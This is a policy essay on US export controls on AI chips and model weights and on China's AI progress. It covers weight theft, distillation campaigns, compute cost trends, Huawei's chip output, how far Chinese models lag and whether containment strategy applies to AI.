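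BIS defended the exemption for open models on the grounds that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". *The open weight paradox*, an essay that quotes this passage, calls the control on closed models largely symbolic. That is true of voluntary spread, because the owner of a valuable closed model already has strong reasons not to hand over the file. The control would have had more effect on where American companies could keep copies abroad and how well they had to guard them. BIS dropped it in May 2025 along with the rest of the rule, before anyone had to comply.

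### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model gets the same kind of file as someone who downloads an open one, and needs the same chips to run it. He also needs software to run the model, and has to work out the model's design if he didn't steal that too. His copy starts to fall behind as soon as the owner releases a new version. But the owner can't get the copy back, and Barnett points out that even a government that deleted a model could not prove to others that no copies remained.

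Weights can leak without elaborate spying. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly.

The Diffusion Rule set security standards for foreign data centres that wanted advance approval to receive chips. Operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines, vet the staff and limit how fast data could leave. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights through it within six months, it could offer only a narrow service, such as answering questions. For a one-terabyte model, that works out at

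10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63 kilobytes per second.

At about 4 bytes per token, this is roughly 16,000 tokens per second. A popular chatbot sends its users more than that, so a limit on volume alone would have cut off honest customers. The rule therefore restricted what busy interfaces could do as well as how much they could send.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model on them, without needing the stronger model's weights. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

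A larger campaign is still cheap. Ten billion tokens of answers would cost about $150,000 at $15 per million tokens, a common price for a good American model in 2025. Training a model with 72 billion parameters on them takes

6 × 72 billion × 10 billion ≈ 4.3 × 10²¹ operations,

or about 16 days on a single server of eight H100s. But Alibaba had first trained the Qwen model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1,800 times as much computing. A company that distils an American model still has to build a good model to start from, or download one.

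In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around bans on Chinese customers through proxy services called "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Three of the six, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.AI, had models in OpenRouter's top five that July.

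The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Their evidence of large-scale distillation is detailed, but some of the details conflict. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then the campaign must have lasted beyond mid-2025.

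China's commerce ministry answered the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report for the state-run Global Times that the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been milder in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne. The ministry is right that the technique is common, and distillation is not itself illegal, but these points are a weaker defence of using proxies to evade a supplier's terms.

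The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The second view fits the numbers better. A large model trains on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens of answers from American models cannot have replaced most of the training. They can still matter a lot at the end of training, when a developer is teaching a model to reason or write software and has little computing power to spare for finding good examples by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined.

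AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found military researchers training defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The chip controls are meant to prevent this kind of use, but it needed very little American hardware in China.

So far the companies have done most of the work to block distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing models on their output. The advisory urges American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could do real harm if a company mistakes an honest customer for a distiller. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, to make it harder to extract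 the model's reasoning.

These defences may help settle the disagreement. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, Chinese models should fall further behind as American companies get better at blocking it.

### Published methods

Papers, code and experienced engineers carry know-how from one company to another. The recipient doesn't get a trained model and must still pay for a full training run, but it avoids paying for the failed experiments that came before. The Bucy panel of 1976 thought such know-how mattered more than finished machines. Know-how also flows from China to the United States. DeepSeek published how it trained R1, and American researchers quickly began copying the method.

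The United States has tried to control know-how before and mostly failed. It used to classify strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP, and copies spread abroad. Customs officials investigated him for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the controls.

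Companies have had more success by keeping their methods secret. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When methods are kept secret, they spread mainly through leaks, job moves and independent discovery. A government that wanted to go further would have to monitor people. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but admits that this fails if they move to a country that won't cooperate.

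Chip controls may also make published methods less valuable to the developers they restrict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If other methods behave the same way, a developer short of chips gains less from the same paper. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments were far smaller than any commercial training run.

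### How fast a capability gets cheaper

Even if nobody published, stole or distilled anything, a given capability would spread as it became cheaper to reproduce. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and operations produce performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money invested, *f*ₕ converts it into operations, *f*ₐ converts those into performance, and *p* is the result. As both conversions improve, two things happen. The access effect is that the same performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead too.

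Together, the two effects let the leader stay ahead while everything it could do a few years ago becomes widely available. The lead shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest laboratory gains nothing by spending more on digit recognition. A model that finds ships in satellite photographs may also become good enough that a better one is of little extra use to a navy.

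The speed of the access effect depends on how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ *r*³ after three years. At a threefold annual fall, that is about 4 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was a tenfold annual fall, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The last column of the table gives the training time on 758 H100s, about the most that a Chinese company can rent in one data centre without a licence under the November 2026 rule.

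| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Time on 758 H100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| 2× | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 16 months |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Under 5 months |
| 10× | 10²³ | 4 days |
| 50× | 8 × 10²⁰ | 45 minutes |

The best guess is that a customer renting below the threshold could finish, in less than a week, a training run that was out of reach three years earlier. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold to block the same capability, and each cut would restrict more customers whom nobody worries about.

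The fastest estimated rates of algorithmic progress are hard to believe over long periods. Epoch AI observes that a tenfold annual gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, almost six years apart, would add up to a factor of about a million, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Better training data probably explains much of the gain, and some of that data comes from distillation, so a developer without access to a stronger model's answers would see slower gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower annual range of twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. The higher estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is based on models that reached an existing level of capability with less compute than any earlier model.

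Running a model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year. A recipient of weights that needs two servers today may therefore need fewer next year.

### Containing the technology

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, starts from the same trend in *Containment for AI* (2024) and calls for a response on the scale of the early Cold War. He would combine licensing, audits, treaties and technical safety work with changes inside AI companies, such as hiring their critics. He takes from Kennan the idea of a long effort on many fronts, but says he does not mean containment in Kennan's geopolitical sense. He wants to control AI itself, so the United States and China would have to work together.

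Kennan thought patience was worthwhile because Soviet leaders could decide that an advance was hopeless and pull back, and because their system might mellow or break up. That reasoning doesn't apply to a technology, which has no leaders to discourage and gets cheaper every year that governments keep their controls in place.

Suleyman describes how one printing press in the 1440s became about 1,000 within fifty years, and concludes that AI will inevitably spread everywhere too. If so, a plan to contain AI by checking its spread looks doomed. He replies that containment also means limiting the harm AI does once it has spread, but much of that work is preparing society rather than containing AI.

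He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception to his rule. Governments slowed their spread with a treaty, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that even this was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but the number needed for a given capability keeps falling.

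Barnett proposes a more concrete version of containment that partly answers this objection. Governments would ban training runs above a set number of operations, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training cheaper. They could enforce these limits far more easily than a ban on running an existing model, because training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips. The plan depends on starting before anyone has trained a dangerous model, and on China agreeing to inspections.

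### A buffer of time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that denying terrorists access to a dangerous capability can only buy time. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", and says governments should use it to prepare, for instance by helping power companies fix their software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controls on who gets AI become less practical as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses as well as bad ones.

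Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. She thinks chip controls can reduce the number of companies able to build the largest clusters but are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement. A fixed capability that needs a world-class cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years.

Truman paid for a buffer of space in Greece, which could last as long as somebody defended it. Toner's is a buffer of time, which runs out however well anyone guards it, so its value depends on what people build in the meantime. That value is easier to judge than the Greek buffer's, because quiet on the Greek border could mean either that the barrier was working or that nobody was coming. Nobody can tell whether terrorists would have struck without the buffer of time, but an official can count how many power companies have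 fixed their software and hire friendly hackers to test their defences.

Kennan also wanted to buy time, but for the Soviet Union to change, whereas Toner wants the defender to use the time to change, which doesn't require predicting anything about the rival.

Her buffer may be too short to be of much use. If a capability first takes *C* operations, and small groups can afford *c*, then without any leaks

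buffer in years = log(*C* ÷ *c*) ÷ log *r*.

Suppose *C* is 10²⁶ and *c* is 10²³, about a year's work for eight H100s. The buffer is 6.3 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 3 years at tenfold and 1.8 years at fiftyfold. But attackers will use whichever channel opens first. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese companies publish many of their best ones. If a published model has the dangerous capability, anyone with a couple of servers can use it immediately, however much compute it would take to train. With a seven-month lag, a country would have very little time to repair its power grid.

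Some threats may have no defence, however fast defenders work. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that even a better model could not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. If adaptation fails, governments can't easily go back to denying access, because the model files will already have been copied widely.

Toner concedes that fast progress could overwhelm her strategy. She suggests lengthening the buffer by keeping new frontier models private for longer and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts before they arrive. Delaying open releases would now require Chinese companies to cooperate, and Washington has little influence over them.

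Chip controls can somewhat delay a rival that has to train its own models, but the delay shrinks as training methods improve faster. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's compute needs log 10 ÷ log *r* years to match what the leader can do today. That is about two years if *r* is 3, one year if it is 10, and seven months if it is 50.

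## What the controls have done to China's AI and to its policy

Kennan expected steady pressure to change the Soviet Union itself. Washington hopes for less from the chip controls, which are supposed to keep the United States ahead and American chips out of Chinese weapons. Four years after the first rule, the evidence of how the controls have affected China's computing power is fairly good. The evidence on Chinese policy is thinner, and much of it goes against what Kennan hoped for.

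### China's share of the world's computing power

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, based these shares largely on customs records, so they show where the chips are, not who uses them.

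China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's median estimate put at 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100), or about a third of everything China had. Including them would raise the share to about 7.5 per cent. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and neither count includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

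China's largest sites are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

### Huawei and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. The Ascends are also much weaker, so in H100-equivalents Huawei's estimated output is 880,000, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6 per cent.

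Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But if a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, they offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for running trained models.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
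|---|---|
| Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory from further smuggling | 80,000 |

Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before BIS cut off those purchases in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

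More memory will help Huawei less than it might seem, because

gap in computing output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte.

In 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which gives it a lead of about 200 times in total computing power. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, so Nvidia's total lead would be about 100 times. Without advanced lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as tightly as Nvidia's manufacturer can. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

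These are forecasts, and Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese companies also make AI chips, although they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Huawei also plans to connect as many as 8,192 chips in a single system, which could make up for some of the weakness of the individual chips. But Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia's chips.

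The controls have had their clearest effect here. The United States and its allies restrict both things Huawei lacks, and if Huawei could buy Korean memory freely, it would have little reason to build half its chips around slower memory.

### How many months behind

Chinese AI models trail American models by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. Epoch AI compared the models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. It found that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months.

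The American government's estimate is similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI treats models as students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values that best fit the results, then finds when an American model first had the same ability. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times V4's. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

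In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference from CAISI's results. On a published mathematics contest, V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, and BIS looks better if the gap is wide, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

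In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce) quotes a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

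A week after the announcement, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which included a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. A model can be close to the frontier in general office work but far behind in hacking, and the hacking gap probably matters more for national security.

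Some press reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent. These percentages are a poor measure of how far behind China is in time, because scores bunch together near the top of a test as every model improves.

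The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Because the leading open models are Chinese, China's overall lag on the index is probably no longer than that. Most of the careful estimates therefore put the lag between four and eight months.

A month's lead also means a larger gap in scores than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since models that reason before answering arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't. A seven-month lead equals about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

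### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Larger companies now report the same shortage. In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

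Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company can blame the controls for its own delays, but Tencent and Alibaba had reason to play down the shortage because investors dislike hearing that growth will slow.

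### How much of the gap comes from the controls

The catch-up formula, which assumes equally good methods on both sides, gives a rough answer. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power and *r* is again the yearly fall in compute needed,

gap in years = log *R* ÷ log *r*.

With shares of 72 and 10 per cent of the world total, *R* is 7.2. Nobody knows what it would have been without the controls, but Chinese buyers used to provide 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If the shares had been 60 and 25 per cent, *R* would have been 2.4.

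| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gap at today's shares | Gap without controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 22 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 10× | 10 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 50× | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

The measured gap of four to eight months is much smaller than the first row's figure. Either compute needs are falling quickly, or something else is helping Chinese developers keep up, such as distillation, rented chips or better engineering. In the last two rows, the controls account for three to six months of the gap.

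National totals only approximate what matters, which is how much computing each laboratory can devote to its best model. American companies use much of their computing to serve customers. Chinese companies might also have bought fewer chips than the table assumes, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch AI's estimate. Beijing itself has kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell.

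Epoch AI's series on the Chinese lag starts in 2023, after the first rule, so it can't show how large the lag was before the controls. Data centres that already rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies need licences by 17 February 2027, but American developers are cracking down on distillation at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. Moonshot's records of what it trained, and on how many chips, would help to separate the two effects.

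### Self-sufficiency

China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030. So the controls can only have sped up an existing policy. More recently, China launched a state venture fund worth about $138 billion for AI, chips and other technologies, according to King's College London.

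The controls did change who had reason to support that policy. Epoch AI notes that Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and still do when they can get them. Before 2022, they therefore had little reason to put up with unreliable Chinese software. Now they give Huawei business that it could not have won in open competition, and its engineers learn from their complaints what to fix.

Beijing has also turned away American chips. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that Washington would not sell China its best chips but wanted to sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Kennan had warned that publicly humiliating a rival makes it harder for that rival to concede, and Lutnick's remarks seem to have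 had a similar effect on China's willingness to buy chips.

Chinese regulators soon banned purchases of the H20 and another cut-down Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The regulators also resisted the H200. According to IFP, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing's approval.

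This policy keeps a lot of computing power out of China. If 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong in November, Beijing was holding back about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. Beijing would have let the chips in if it were thinking only about the next AI model.

### Rare earths and the answer to the November rule

China's strongest means of retaliation is its hold on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. China introduced the first licensing requirements in April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs, so SemiAnalysis is only partly right to describe that year's cutoff of rare earths and magnets as a backlash against the chip controls.

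The link to export controls is clearer in two other cases. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its rule on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025, ten days after the affiliates rule, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. These copied the American method of controlling foreign products, covering some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. After Trump and Xi met, the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended the rare earth controls.

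The Soviet Union had no comparable hold on the American economy. Washington and Beijing each put pressure on the other, and for a time China's was more effective. According to SemiAnalysis, Lutnick said that Washington had to allow Nvidia's sales again to restart Chinese shipments of these materials.

China responded angrily to the November 2026 rule, but its threat to retaliate was conditional. The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries, and threatened countermeasures if it insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It also said it hoped to settle the matter through consultation. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Xi and Trump were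 due to meet within days (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), which gave both ministries a reason to sound firm without committing themselves.

### Would pressure make China mellow?

Kennan's hope rested on Soviet exhaustion, a lopsided economy and an uncertain succession.

China fits the economic part of the doctrine badly. It has serious problems, including a long property slump and a shrinking population, but it is the world's largest manufacturer and already makes advanced chips. It has also produced more energy than the United States since 2010, according to TIME, and AI data centres need a lot of electricity. A shortage of AI chips handicaps such an economy but does not come close to exhausting it.

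Succession is a better match. Xi Jinping is 73, abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has no obvious heir. A struggle over who follows him could change Chinese policy more than any export rule. But it is unclear how the controls could cause one, and the winner might be more hostile.

Kennan also thought outside pressure would work because a movement convinced it was destined to win could not face frustration forever without adjusting. Each failed advance would be evidence against its doctrine. Chip controls don't have that effect on a government whose doctrine is self-reliance. Every new restriction is evidence that Chinese officials were right to distrust foreign suppliers, and it strengthens those who want to spend more on Huawei.

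Cutting China off from the frontier may also frustrate Beijing less than Americans expect. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care and government, rather than to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Models a few months behind the best may be good enough for many of those uses.

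Kennan's remark that a government can make enemies by treating others as enemies fits the exchange of controls in 2024 and 2025. Each side described its own measures as defensive and took the other's as proof of hostility. Still, China had already restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands, so it did not learn the tactic from the American chip rules. Those rules probably made China more willing to use it against the United States.

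### The case for a compute lead

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that denying chips to China gives democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. In an earlier essay, he argued that a coalition with a clear lead could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing with it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

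The evidence on chips supports the first step. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. If China can't make enough chips, each chip Nvidia sells there adds to China's supply instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The lead also matters more if AI soon does much of the work of improving AI, because a gap of a few months might then be hard to close.

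The argument that a lead over China makes AI safer is weaker. A company can slow down without being overtaken only if its closest rival is far behind, and an American laboratory's closest rivals are usually other American laboratories.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50. He argues that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write for its software, which keeps the world's AI built on American technology, and that the controls send those developers to Huawei. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but analysts without that interest also expect the latest curbs to strengthen Beijing's efforts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

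IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, and that Beijing will create demand for Huawei's chips whatever Nvidia sells. Events since have supported both points. Huawei has enough customers but is short of memory, and Chinese regulators held up the H200 when Washington allowed it.

Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Once Chinese memory production catches up, perhaps around 2030, Huawei will need customers, and its software will have improved with each year that Chinese developers had to use it. Washington could try to prevent this by selling China chips while still refusing to sell it the machines and memory needed to make them. But China would then get far more computing power in the years when Huawei is weakest.

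Dependence is also hard to use as leverage, because it works only if China believes that Washington might cut off the supply, and a buyer who believes that will look for another supplier. After Washington banned, allowed and then taxed H20 sales within five months, no Chinese company could safely rely on Nvidia.

### Bargaining over limits

Suleyman and Barnett both want the United States and China to agree on limits. Their best argument is that neither country can make AI safe alone. If an American company delays a dangerous model, a Chinese company may publish a similar one months later, and no export rule can undo the release.

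The Cold War record is mixed on whether a lead helps in such talks. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs in 1946 but could not get Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan. The first treaties limiting nuclear missiles came in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal. But the 1987 treaty abolishing a class of missiles followed an American build-up and came when the Soviet economy was in trouble.

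A country that is behind may see a limit as a way to keep it behind. But if Chan is right about Beijing's aims, a cap on the largest training runs would hurt China less than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. The two governments have already reached one small agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though they set up no way to verify compliance.

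The American lead in chips gives Washington bargaining power, but its negotiators have not used it to get limits on AI. So far they have mostly traded chip controls for other things. Washington allowed H20 sales to China again while seeking rare earths, and suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade truce.

### Ten to fifteen years

Kennan's ten to fifteen years would be a very long time in AI. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 28 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. At 14 points a year, ten to fifteen years would add 140 to 210 points, or five to seven and a half times that rise. Nobody knows whether the trend will last or what such a score would mean.

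Forecasts of when AI will surpass people vary widely. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it might be only a year or two away. The combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 was a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

The chip controls make most sense if the early dates are right, because they hold China back most strongly until about 2030, before its memory makers have caught up. If the decisive years come in the 2040s, China will have had two decades to build the industry that the controls encouraged. Mellowing needs the later dates, since it takes a decade or more even on Kennan's hopeful supposition, and took four decades in the Soviet case. Policymakers therefore can't count on both winning a short race and waiting for China to change.

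A lead of four to eight months is enough to test a model thoroughly, or to fix the worst software flaws it can find before a Chinese model finds them. The BIS rules don't require American companies to use the time for either purpose. The two models ahead of Kimi K3 in July came from competing American companies, and neither company could have paused for eight months without losing its place to the other. The three chip bills now attached to the defence bill would protect or lengthen the American lead, but as described so far they don't regulate how the companies use it.
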